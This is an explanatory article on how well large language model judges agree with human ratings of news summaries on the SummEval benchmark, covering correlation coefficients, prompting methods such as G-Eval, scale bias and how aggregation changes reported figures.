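# How well LLM judges agree with human raters on news summaries: the reported correlations and whether they hold up

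## What is compared when a model's scores are checked against human ratings

Automatic summarisation is the task of producing a short text that carries the main information of a longer one. Much of the research on it deals with news, partly because some news sites publish their articles with short summaries, which models can learn from. A summarisation system, meaning any model or method that writes summaries, turns an article into a few sentences, and someone then has to judge whether they are good.

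Human readers are the most trusted judges of a summary's quality, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have long wanted a program whose scores could replace theirs. Since 2023 the leading candidate has been a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to grade the summary. To test one, researchers usually have it score summaries that people have already rated, then compute a correlation coefficient from the two sets of scores. A coefficient of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the model and the people put the summaries in exactly the same order. On the SummEval benchmark, the published coefficients have mostly fallen between about 0.4 and 0.55, which is usually called a moderate correlation.

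Researchers call this check meta-evaluation because it evaluates the grading method rather than the summaries. Early studies tested whether a method could tell human-written summaries from machine-written ones, according to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024). The prevailing view now is that a good method should mirror human judgement, and researchers usually use correlation as a proxy for this.

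### Counting shared words

Before LLMs, the default metric was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which dates from 2004. It measures how much wording a machine's summary shares with a reference summary, written by a person for the same article. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

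An example shows the weakness of counting shared words. Suppose the reference reads "The guard slipped on a manhole cover". A summary that reads "A soldier fell outside the palace" shares only "a" and "the" with it, though both may be true and useful. "The guard never slipped on a manhole cover" contains all seven words of the reference but contradicts it.

The references are often poor, too. Much of this work takes them from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), experts gave those references an average of 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for LEAD-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article. Many of the references were bullet points run together, and some contained links and teasers for other articles.

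Better references would help only to a limited extent, because people summarise the same article in very different ways. *References Matter* (2025) scored human-written summaries of the SummEval articles against other people's summaries of the same articles, and they averaged only about 28.5 out of 100 on one version of ROUGE-L. Within a single article, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human-written summaries spanned about 35 points on average, compared with fewer than 20 for the summarisation systems' summaries. With one reference per article, drawing a different set of references could also change how the systems ranked, and the rankings from two sets agreed very weakly to moderately.

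Automatic metrics can also underrate better systems. Dai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goyal and others of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. People preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of systems trained specifically for the task, although GPT-3's scored much lower on the automatic metrics. Even so, 79% of the recent summarisation papers surveyed in *References Matter* used ROUGE.

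### A model as the grader

An LLM judge can score a summary without a reference summary, using only the article and a written instruction. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical prompt. It begins with an instruction to rate one summary of one news article on one quality, followed by a definition of that quality, a scale from 1 to 5 and a few steps to work through. The article, the summary and a blank form for the score come last. The definition of coherence matches the one in Fabbri and colleagues' paper word for word, so the model works from much the same description as the human raters did.

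A judge can also rank several summaries or pick the better of two. In each case, the appeal is that a model can grade thousands of summaries faster and more cheaply than people can. The judge still has to be validated, and the test for this has changed little. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, describe agreement with human judgements as the typical way to validate an LLM judge. They use SummEval ratings to argue that this test is too coarse.

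### What is in SummEval

Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail and collected one summary of each article from each of 16 systems, 1,600 in total. The systems date from 2017 to 2019. Some are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the article, and the rest are abstractive, meaning they write new ones. The strongest were T5, BART and Pegasus, which had learned from large amounts of general text before being trained to summarise. GPT-2 is the closest of the 16 to a present-day chatbot.

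(The count is less tidy than it looks. Fabbri and colleagues write of 16 systems, but their table of human ratings lists 17, among them LEAD-3 and two versions of Pegasus. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) accordingly counts 1,700 summaries from 17 models. Most later work uses 1,600.)

Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5, higher being better, on four qualities, or aspects:

- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together. A coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence and is not "a heap of related information".
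- Consistency is factual agreement with the article. The article has to support every statement in the summary, and raters took points off for invented facts.
- Fluency is the quality of the sentences one by one: grammar, capital letters, formatting, no fragments.
- Relevance is the choice of content. The summary should contain only what is important in the article, and raters took points off for repetition and padding.

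A summary can score high on one aspect and low on another. Experts rated two summaries of an article about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One repeats the word "camera" three times in a row, and they gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The other reads fairly smoothly but has unclear pronouns and factual errors, and it received 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. A single grade for "quality" would hide these differences, so most studies prompt the judge separately for each aspect and report four correlation coefficients and their average.

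Eight people rated each summary. Five were crowd workers in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 97%. The other three counted as experts because they had written about summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. The raters saw each article next to five summaries, always including the reference, in random order. Rating all 1,600 summaries produced 12,800 sets of four scores.

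The human score for a summary is normally an average over several raters. Fabbri and colleagues tested ROUGE and other metrics against only the experts' scores, because the crowd workers' scores had almost no relation to them.

### Three ways to put a number on agreement

For one article and one aspect of quality, each summary has two scores, one from the human raters and one from the judge. A correlation coefficient reduces these two sets of scores to a single value between −1 and 1. Studies in this literature use three coefficients, which give different values on the same data. The following invented example uses five summaries.

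| Summary | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's r works on the scores themselves. Write x for a human score, y for the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ for their means:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

The top of the fraction grows when summaries that people rate above average also get above-average scores from the judge. In the example, the means are 3 and 3.3. The top is 4.5 and the bottom is √(10 × 4.3), or about 6.56, so r is about 0.69.

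Spearman's rho throws the scores away and keeps the ranks. With d for the difference between a summary's two ranks and n for the number of summaries, and as long as no two summaries tie:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

The squared differences in the table are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs. Five summaries make ten pairs. For each pair, ask whether the judge and the people prefer the same summary. Let C be the number of pairs on which they do, and D the number on which they do not:

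τ = (C − D) / [ n(n − 1)/2 ]

The judge disagrees with the human raters on A and C, on B and C, and on D and E. They agree on the other seven pairs, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

So the same ten scores give 0.69, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the coefficient, and none of these is a mistake. All three coefficients measure whether the summaries that people rate higher also tend to get higher scores from the judge, but not whether a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a person. If the judge took a full point off every score, none of the coefficients would change, so a judge can be far harsher or more generous than people and still correlate with them perfectly.

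### Why tau looks smaller

A gap between rho and tau like the one in the example is expected. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the relation for scores that follow a normal distribution. If the underlying Pearson correlation is r, the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin(r), and in large samples the expected rho approaches (6/π) arcsin(r/2). Rho is therefore close to r, and tau is well below both. At r = 0.5, rho is about 0.48 and tau is 0.33, and at r = 0.7, rho is about 0.68 and tau is about 0.49.

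For data that aren't normally distributed, tau tends to be lower than rho but isn't always. According to the limits Xu and colleagues give, a rho of 0.514 in a long list without ties is compatible with any tau from about 0.01 to 0.68. On SummEval, tau does come out lower. Liu and colleagues report both coefficients for all but one of the methods they compare on it. Their judge, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, reached a rho of 0.514 and a tau of 0.418, averaged over the four aspects. ROUGE-1 had a rho of 0.192 and a tau of 0.150, and ROUGE-L had 0.165 and 0.128. The gap for the GPT-4 judge is narrower than the formulas for normally distributed data imply, since a rho of 0.514 would go with a tau of about 0.36. This is not very surprising, because averages of a few whole-number ratings are far from normally distributed.

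Correlations of 0.51 and 0.42 can both come from the same judge scoring the same summaries, as these two do, so a study that reports the higher number did not necessarily test a better judge.

Tau has one real advantage, which is that it translates into plain language. With no ties, every pair is either an agreement or a disagreement. If p is the share of agreements, then tau is p minus (1 − p), and turning that around gives

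p = (1 + τ)/2

*Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a tau of 0.60, which means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% do not. By the same arithmetic, the GPT-4 judge's tau of 0.418 means that about 71% of pairs agree. Sixteen summaries of one article make 120 pairs, so the judge would order about 85 of them as the experts did. ROUGE-1, with a tau of 0.150, would match the experts on about 69, and a coin toss would match them on about 60.

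The 71% is approximate because some summaries tie. The average of three whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 13 values, so at least two of an article's 16 summaries must have the same human score. A study's tau depends on how it counts these ties and on whether it computes the coefficient separately for each article or from each system's average score.

### What counts as moderate

No authority fixes the meaning of "moderate". Akoglu (2018), in *User's guide to correlation coefficients*, sets three published conventions side by side: one from a psychology textbook by Dancey and Reidy, one from the political science department at Quinnipiac University, and one by Chan from medicine. *interpret_r*, a help page for the statistical software package effectsize, lists several more, among them those of Cohen, of Evans, and of Funder and Ozer. Applied to the two coefficients of the GPT-4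 judge, they give these labels:

| Convention | Rho of 0.514 | Tau of 0.418 |
|---|---|---|
| Dancey and Reidy | moderate | moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | strong | strong |
| Chan | fair | fair |
| Cohen (1988) | large | moderate |
| Evans (1996) | moderate | moderate |
| Funder and Ozer (2019) | very large | very large |

Cohen puts the border between moderate and large at 0.5, so the same judge shows large agreement if the researcher reports rho and moderate agreement if the researcher reports tau. Under Evans's rule, which calls everything from 0.4 up to 0.6 moderate, normally distributed scores with an r of 0.5 have a moderate rho but a weak tau of 0.33. Akoglu's chart is for Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients only, so the table above applies some of these conventions to tau even though they weren't meant for it.

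Mate, Bushnell and colleagues (2022), in *What is with all these different correlation thresholds?*, found 25 different sets of conventions for describing the strength of a correlation. Authors had used words like "strong" and "large" for anything from 0.40 to 1.00. The conventions depend partly on the field. In the behavioural and social sciences, where many causes act at once and correlations tend to be low, 0.30 to 0.40 can already count as moderate to high. In work on developing measurement instruments, the usual band for moderate is 0.40 to 0.60. People want to use LLM judges as measuring instruments, so the second standard seems fairer. By that standard, a rho between 0.4 and 0.55 is moderate.

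Researchers on summarisation use the word "moderate" loosely. Cong and colleagues combined the ratings of 17 fairly small LLM judges on SummEval and called the resulting rho of 0.371 moderate. Fabbri and colleagues described the older metrics' correlations with coherence as "weak or moderate", though most had a tau below 0.3. Readers learn little from the adjective alone, so Akoglu's advice to state the coefficient is sound.

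The rho of 0.514 that Liu and colleagues reported counts as moderate agreement by the cut-offs of Evans, of Dancey and Reidy, and of work on measurement instruments, though other conventions would call it anything from fair to very large. It is harder to say whether the agreement holds up. The figure comes from one way of averaging, three experts, 16 systems that are now very old, and 100 articles from a single collection. Any of these could have raised or lowered it.

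## How the models were made to score summaries, and the coefficients reported

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and researchers have to turn these into a grade. Since 2023 they have had models fill in a form, award stars, choose from a list of descriptions, or give a reason and then a score. The best-known procedure is G-Eval, which produced the rho of 0.514 and the tau of 0.418. Many later studies reuse its prompts or compare their results with its results.

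### G-Eval's procedure

People write only the first two parts of a G-Eval prompt, the task description and the definition of the aspect being scored, with its scale. Liu and colleagues use a task description that closely resembles instructions for human raters, including a request to keep the document open while reviewing.

Liu and colleagues then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model write the steps itself. For coherence it produced three: identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. They call this an automatic chain of thought, after the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, but these steps are general instructions rather than reasoning about a particular summary. The steps can also stray from the definition. The second step includes checking whether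 the summary covers the key points, which SummEval would count as relevance and which has little to do with coherence.

The model completes the full prompt with a number, but Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with simply taking it. On some tasks one digit, such as 3, dominated, so the scores hardly varied. The model also tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt explicitly requested decimals, which left many summaries tied. Their remedy is to use the probability of every possible score:

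score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s takes each value on the scale, and p(s) is the probability that the model answers s. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times, with settings that let the answer vary, and calculating the share of answers that gave each score.

Suppose GPT-4 grades two summaries of an article for coherence, 20 times each. For summary A it answers 3 three times, 4 thirteen times and 5 four times. For summary B it answers 3 eight times, 4 eleven times and 5 once. The weighted scores are:

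A: (0.15 × 3) + (0.65 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 4.05

B: (0.40 × 3) + (0.55 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 3.65

The most common answer is 4 for both summaries, so they would tie without the weighting, but with it A scores higher. When the probabilities come from 20 samples, the weighted score is the average of the 20 answers, so it can change only in steps of 0.05. Each of these two averages has a standard error of about 0.13, so summaries whose true scores differ by 0.1 could easily swap ranks in a second run.

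### How much the procedure adds

Liu and colleagues also ran G-Eval with parts removed. Without the weighting, GPT-4's average rho fell from 0.514 to 0.502, and without the model-written steps it fell to 0.500. The weighting mattered more for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, whose rho fell from 0.401 to 0.346 without it. (GPT-4's tau went up without the weighting, to 0.446, because of the way the coefficient treats ties.)

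The four aspect correlations that Liu and colleagues report for the full GPT-4 judge average 0.523, not the published 0.514, and those for GPT-3.5 average 0.409, not 0.401. These gaps are too large to come from rounding, and the averages for the other methods in the same table are correct. Either the two averages or some of the aspect correlations must be slightly wrong. Later studies have repeated the 0.514. The discrepancy does not change the general picture, but it is nearly as large as the effect of the weighting or of the steps, so the published averages are not quite precise enough to measure those effects.

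Most of the agreement seems to come from GPT-4 itself. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), a different team from G-Eval's, ran GPT-4 once per summary with no scoring criteria in the prompt and got an average rho of 0.493. G-Eval, which used definitions, steps and 20 samples, scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher.

### Other ways to get a score

GPTScore, which Fu and others proposed in 2023, measures how likely a model would be to write the summary, given the article and an instruction, instead of asking the model for a grade. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The assumption is that better summaries are more probable, but a true and useful sentence can lose points for unusual wording. Even so, Liu and colleagues list an average rho of 0.417 for GPTScore, slightly above G-Eval with GPT-3.5. Asking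 for a grade was clearly better than measuring likelihood only when GPT-4 did the grading.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) used much simpler prompts in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They had ChatGPT score each summary on one aspect, either from 0 to 100 or with one to five stars. The prompt included a brief explanation of the aspect and labels for the two ends of the scale, such as "disfluency" and "perfect fluency". ChatGPT usually added a comment to its score, so the researchers used simple rules to extract the number.

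The two scales gave almost the same average rho, 0.425 for the 100-point scale and 0.417 for the stars. When Wang and colleagues added the reference summary to the prompt, the averages fell to 0.402 and 0.411, which is not surprising given how poor many of the CNN/DailyMail references are. ChatGPT with a short, direct prompt did about as well as GPT-3.5 with G-Eval's longer procedure.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, compared two prompts. In reason-then-score, the model writes one sentence of explanation and then a score from 1 to 5. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses from five reasons, labeled A to E, that the researchers supply. For relevance, option A, worth one point, describes a summary that is totally irrelevant to the article, and option C, worth three, describes one that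 is partly relevant. Shen and colleagues tried the multiple-choice version because earlier work had found that the reasons models write do not always make sense.

With reason-then-score, ChatGPT sometimes took points off for faults unrelated to the aspect it was grading, such as repetition when it was grading consistency. Its scores were much lower than the experts'. The multiple-choice scores were closer to the experts' on every aspect except relevance, but the correlations hardly differed. Averaged over the four aspects, rho was 0.386 for reason-then-score and 0.374 for multiple choice, and tau was 0.322 and 0.326 respectively. Changing the prompt can therefore bring a judge's scores closer to human scores without improving how it ranks the summaries.

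Shen and colleagues concluded that both prompts outperform the older automatic metrics, but this depends on the coefficient. One of those metrics is a version of BARTScore, which measures likelihood as GPTScore does but with a much smaller model, BART. On the same summaries, its average rho was 0.41, higher than either ChatGPT prompt's, but its average tau was 0.31, slightly lower than both.

Another approach is to search for better instructions. Liu, Yang and colleagues developed a method called AutoCalibrate, in which GPT-4 writes the scoring criteria from examples:

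1. GPT-4 sees a few texts with their human ratings and drafts criteria that would account for them. The researchers repeat this with different examples to get a varied set of drafts.
2. They use each draft to score texts that people have already rated, and keep the drafts with the highest correlation.
3. They show GPT-4 cases where its scores were far from the human ones and have it revise the criteria.
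4. They keep whichever version now correlates best.

AutoCalibrate reached an average rho of 0.529, compared with 0.493 for the same model without criteria. The gain was less than 0.04 even though AutoCalibrate uses human ratings to select its criteria. Because of that selection, the result partly measures how well a judge can be fitted to a group of raters.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried to improve the judges' instructions without using human ratings. They used five models as judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split SummEval's rating guidelines into separate clauses, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had Opus 5.5 rewrite those. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters, then rose by 0.069 across the five judges. Their agreement with the experts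 did not improve, and tau changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

All these methods grade one summary at a time. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, found that grading several at once lowered the correlation. Their judge was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each level of a scale and writes no text. When Jev graded each summary separately, its average rho within an article was 0.647. When it graded all 16 summaries of an article in one prompt, rho fell to 0.587 because the order of the summaries affected the scores. Averaging over eight orders brought it back to 0.647. Comparing the summaries in pairs gave a rho 0.052 lower than separate grading, even when Jev saw every pair in both orders. These coefficients are for overall quality and are higher than the usual averages over aspects.

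### The averages side by side

Several newer studies have tested other models on SummEval. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) used G-Eval's prompts with 12 models or settings. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) tested small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *SLMJury* (2026) also covers small models, including Microsoft's Phi-4. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) compared Jev with their own judge, RubriX, which they trained to match a text with the description of the level it deserves.

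The table gives averages over the four aspects, except in its last two rows. The "level" column shows how each study grouped the summaries. A summary-level coefficient is the average of the coefficients computed for each article. A pooled coefficient is computed from all the summaries together. Larionov and colleagues call their tau "segment-level", a term from machine translation research that could mean either.

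| Study | Judge or metric | Rho | Tau | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.165–0.205 | 0.128–0.161 | summary |
| Liu and colleagues | GPTScore | 0.417 | – | summary |
| Liu and colleagues | UniEval (trained evaluator) | 0.474 | 0.377 | summary |
| Liu and colleagues | G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.320 | summary |
| Liu and colleagues | G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.418 | summary |
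| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, four prompts | 0.402–0.425 | 0.348–0.378 | summary |
| Shen and colleagues | ChatGPT, two prompts | 0.374–0.386 | 0.322–0.326 | pooled, 12 systems |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4, reason-then-score | 0.482 | 0.427 | pooled, 12 systems |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 without criteria | 0.493 | 0.443 | summary |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | AutoCalibrate, GPT-4 | 0.529 | 0.474 | summary |
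| Larionov and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.399 | segment |
| Larionov and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | – | 0.351 | segment |
| Larionov and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.346 | segment |
| Larionov and colleagues | o3-mini, three settings | – | 0.333–0.337 | segment |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, plain-text answers | 0.372 | 0.322 | summary |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, plain-text answers | 0.498 | 0.439 | summary |
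| *SLMJury* | Phi-4 | 0.520 | – | – |
| Paramasivam and Rajkumar | RubriX | 0.483 | – | summary |
| Paramasivam and Rajkumar | Jev | 0.541 | – | summary |
| Han and Kim | Panel of five 2026 models | – | 0.49–0.52 | pooled, 20 articles |
| Yamamoto and Kuroki | Claude Sonnet 4.5, G-Eval prompts | 0.712 | – | summary, aspects combined |
| Yamamoto and Kuroki | GPT-5.6 Sol, G-Eval prompts | 0.721 | – | summary, aspects combined |

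Liu and colleagues wrote that G-Eval with GPT-4 beat all previous methods "by a large margin". It beat ROUGE by more than 0.3, but its gain over UniEval was only 0.04 in both rho and tau, or 0.05 in rho if the aspect figures are right and the printed average is wrong. UniEval dates from 2022 and uses T5, a much smaller model, which its developers trained to evaluate text by answering questions about it. UniEval's tau of 0.377 means that it orders about 83 of an article's 120 pairs of summaries as the experts do, compared with about 85 for G-Eval with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval did worse than UniEval.

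The main change in 2023 was therefore convenience. UniEval needed special training, whereas anyone can prompt GPT-4 and redefine the aspect being scored whenever they like.

### Whether stronger models have raised the figure

Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the correlation with human ratings. Liu and colleagues measured a gain of about 0.11. Shen and colleagues, who pooled their summaries and used a different prompt, measured a gain of about 0.10 from ChatGPT to GPT-4. This is the best-supported improvement in the table because two studies with different methods found it.

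Progress since then is less clear. DeepSeek V3, which came out more than a year after GPT-4, had the highest average in the tests by Larionov and colleagues, with a tau of 0.399. That is slightly below the 0.418 of G-Eval with GPT-4, though the two may not be calculated the same way. The more noticeable change is that models small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card now do about as well on this benchmark as GPT-4 did in 2023. Qwen3-8B reached a rho of 0.498 in the tests by Deng and colleagues, who used the same summary-level measure as Liu and colleagues. Phi-4, with about 14 billion parameters, averages 0.520 over the four aspects in *SLMJury*.

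Jev's rho of 0.541 is the highest in the table among results for separate aspects, but it is less than 0.03 above the published figure for GPT-4. Paramasivam and Rajkumar also leave out any article on which the experts' scores or the judge's scores are all identical, and a choice like this can alone move an average slightly.

The coefficients above 0.7 measure agreement on an overall score, so they aren't directly comparable with coefficients for a single quality such as coherence. Yamamoto and Kuroki averaged the experts' ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance into one human score per summary, and combined the judge's four scores in the same way. Each human score therefore rests on 12 ratings instead of three. Much of the random variation in single ratings cancels out, which makes the score easier to predict.

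Both studies tested Jev, so its results show how much this matters. Yamamoto and Kuroki used G-Eval's prompts and the combined score, and got a rho of 0.701. Paramasivam and Rajkumar, who treated each aspect separately, got 0.541. The two studies worded their prompts differently, but most of the 0.16 gap presumably comes from combining the aspects. If the same gap held for GPT-5.6 Sol, its 0.721 would correspond to about 0.56 on the older aspect-by-aspect measure. That is a guess from a single model, but it suggests a modest improvement on GPT-4's 0.51 rather than a rise to 0.72.

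Han and Kim's results fit this reading. Their panel of five judges had a tau of about 0.5, compared with 0.427 for Shen and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, and both studies pooled their summaries. Part of the difference may come from averaging the five judges' scores, which evens out their individual quirks. Han and Kim's sample was also small, with 320 summaries of 20 articles. The panel agreed with the experts about as well when it used G-Eval's prompts instead of SummEval's guidelines.

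Newer models may also have seen the SummEval ratings in training, since the ratings have been public for years. Yamamoto and Kuroki say they cannot rule this out. If it happened, it would probably make recent judges look better on this benchmark than they are.

The comparison still lacks a summary-level rho for separate aspects from any of the leading models of 2026, which would be the most useful number. On present evidence, the typical correlation has risen from about 0.4 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.5 with GPT-4, and perhaps to 0.55 since then.

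### Reasoning models

Larionov and colleagues wanted to know whether reasoning models make better judges. These are models that developers have trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Grading a summary seems to call for this, since a careful reader would check each claim and weigh several faults. But the reasoning models mostly did worse:

| Model without reasoning | Tau | Reasoning counterpart | Tau |
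|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.399 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.393 | R1 Qwen 32B | 0.355 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.375 | R1 Llama 70B | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.228 | R1 Llama 8B | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.346 | o3-mini | 0.333–0.337 |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. In the next three rows, the reasoning models are smaller models trained to imitate R1. The last row is only a rough match, because OpenAI has not said how o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini are related. However, o3-mini's low, medium and high reasoning settings gave almost identical averages. The main exception to the pattern was consistency, where R1 did far better than V3.

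*SLMJury* also reports lower correlations for reasoning versions of the Phi models than for the standard ones. Phi-4 averages a rho of 0.520, while its two reasoning versions average 0.479 and 0.490. The smaller Phi-4-mini averages 0.375, compared with 0.325 for its reasoning version. This makes it less likely that the result is due only to DeepSeek's training or to one study's prompts.

This may not hold for the newest models. The 2026 studies of larger judges did not test whether it does, because Yamamoto and Kuroki ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim kept each of their judges at or near its lowest reasoning setting.

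### Changing only the numbers on the scale

If a judge understood a five-point scale, its correlation with human ratings would be the same whether the numbers ran from 1 to 5 or from 2 to 6. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked whether this is true of small open models. He had them grade SummEval summaries for coherence on four versions of the scale and computed rho for each:

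| Model | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, moving the scale up by one point cut rho by a third. The usual scale of 1 to 5 worked best for both Qwen models but was the second worst for Llama-3.1-8B, which did best from 3 to 7. A researcher who tried only the usual scale would conclude that Qwen2.5-14B judges coherence much better than Llama-3.1-8B, but on a scale from 3 to 7, Llama-3.1-8B does better.

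The cause appears to be a bias toward particular numbers. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models gave a 4 to a large share of the summaries, whatever their quality, and Qwen2.5-7B tended to give a 2. When most summaries get the same score, there is little variation to correlate with the human ratings.

Models from the same family tend to favour the same numbers, and Fujinuma used this to reduce the problem. His method, contrastive decoding, takes the log-probability that the judge assigns to each score and subtracts a weighted log-probability from a smaller model in the same family:

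log p(judge) − λ log p(smaller model)

The correction removes the advantage of scores that both models favour regardless of the summary. The weight λ controls how strong the correction is. On the 2 to 6 scale, the correction raised Qwen2.5-14B's rho from 0.313 to 0.426. On the 1 to 5 scale, where the bias did less harm, rho rose only from 0.468 to 0.470.

This evidence covers only one aspect and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Fujinuma also took each model's single most likely score, whereas G-Eval weights all the possible scores by their probabilities, which should make it suffer less when one number dominates. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's scores were about as good on a 100-point scale as on a five-star one, so stronger models may be less sensitive to the choice of scale. Still, many studies use judges of the size Fujinuma tested.

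The answer format can also affect the correlation. Deng and colleagues had models give their rating either in a plain sentence or in JSON, a structured format that programs can read easily. With JSON, Llama-3.1-8B's average rho rose from 0.372 to 0.411, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.498 to 0.472. Some of Llama's plain-text answers did not follow the required form, but that does not explain the difference, because rho reached only 0.376 when the researchers used software to force every plain-text answer into that form.

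Because scoring involves so many small choices, results for the same model can differ widely between studies. When coherence is scored from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B's tau is 0.142 in the tests by Larionov and colleagues, 0.262 in Fujinuma's, and 0.311 or 0.368 in those by Deng and colleagues, depending on the answer format. Some of this variation may come from how each study calculated tau, but the spread is more than five times the gap between GPT-4 and UniEval that G-Eval became known for.

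## How the method of calculation changes the coefficient

A benchmark like SummEval produces a grid of scores, with a row for each of its 16 systems and a column for each of its 100 articles. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare two lists, so researchers first have to turn the grid into lists. The same judge's correlation with human raters can be mediocre or nearly perfect depending on how they do this.

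### Three ways to group the scores

For n systems and m articles, xᵢⱼ is the human score of system i's summary of article j, and yᵢⱼ is the judge's score of the same summary. "Corr" stands for any of the three coefficients.

A summary-level correlation compares the summaries of one article with each other, then averages the results over all the articles:

r(summary) = (1/m) × Σⱼ corr[ (x₁ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ), (y₁ⱼ, …, yₙⱼ) ]

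A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over the articles first, giving x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ, and then compares the systems:

r(system) = corr[ (x̄₁, …, x̄ₙ), (ȳ₁, …, ȳₙ) ]

A pooled correlation puts every summary into one long list:

r(pooled) = corr[ (x₁₁, …, xₙₘ), (y₁₁, …, yₙₘ) ]

The right method depends on what the judge is for. Dai and colleagues recommend the system level for deciding which system is better, and the summary level for choosing the best of several candidate summaries. Pooling suits a fixed cut-off, such as holding back every summary that scores below 3, because the scores then have to mean the same thing across articles.

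Summarisation researchers calculate the summary-level figure by averaging correlations, although Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) point out in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* that the result is not strictly a correlation, because correlation coefficients are not additive.

An invented example with three systems and two articles shows how far apart the three results can be:

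| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1, human | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Article 1, judge | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Article 2, human | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Article 2, judge | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average, human | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Average, judge | 3 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

The judge swaps A and B on the first article, and B and C on the second. With three summaries per article, each swap gives a rho of 1 − 12/24, or 0.50, so the summary-level rho is 0.50. When the scores are averaged across articles, people and the judge both rank C first, B second and A third, so the system-level rho is 1.00.

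When the six summaries are pooled, their squared rank differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. It is high mainly because the human raters and the judge both scored every summary of article 2 above every summary of article 1. Nine of the 15 pairs compare summaries of different articles, and the judge orders all nine as the raters did.

Pooling can also lower the coefficient. Suppose the judge's scores were 2 points higher for article 1 and 2 points lower for article 2. The order within each article and the systems' averages would not change, so the first two coefficients would still be 0.50 and 1.00. The pooled rho would drop from 0.89 to −0.66.

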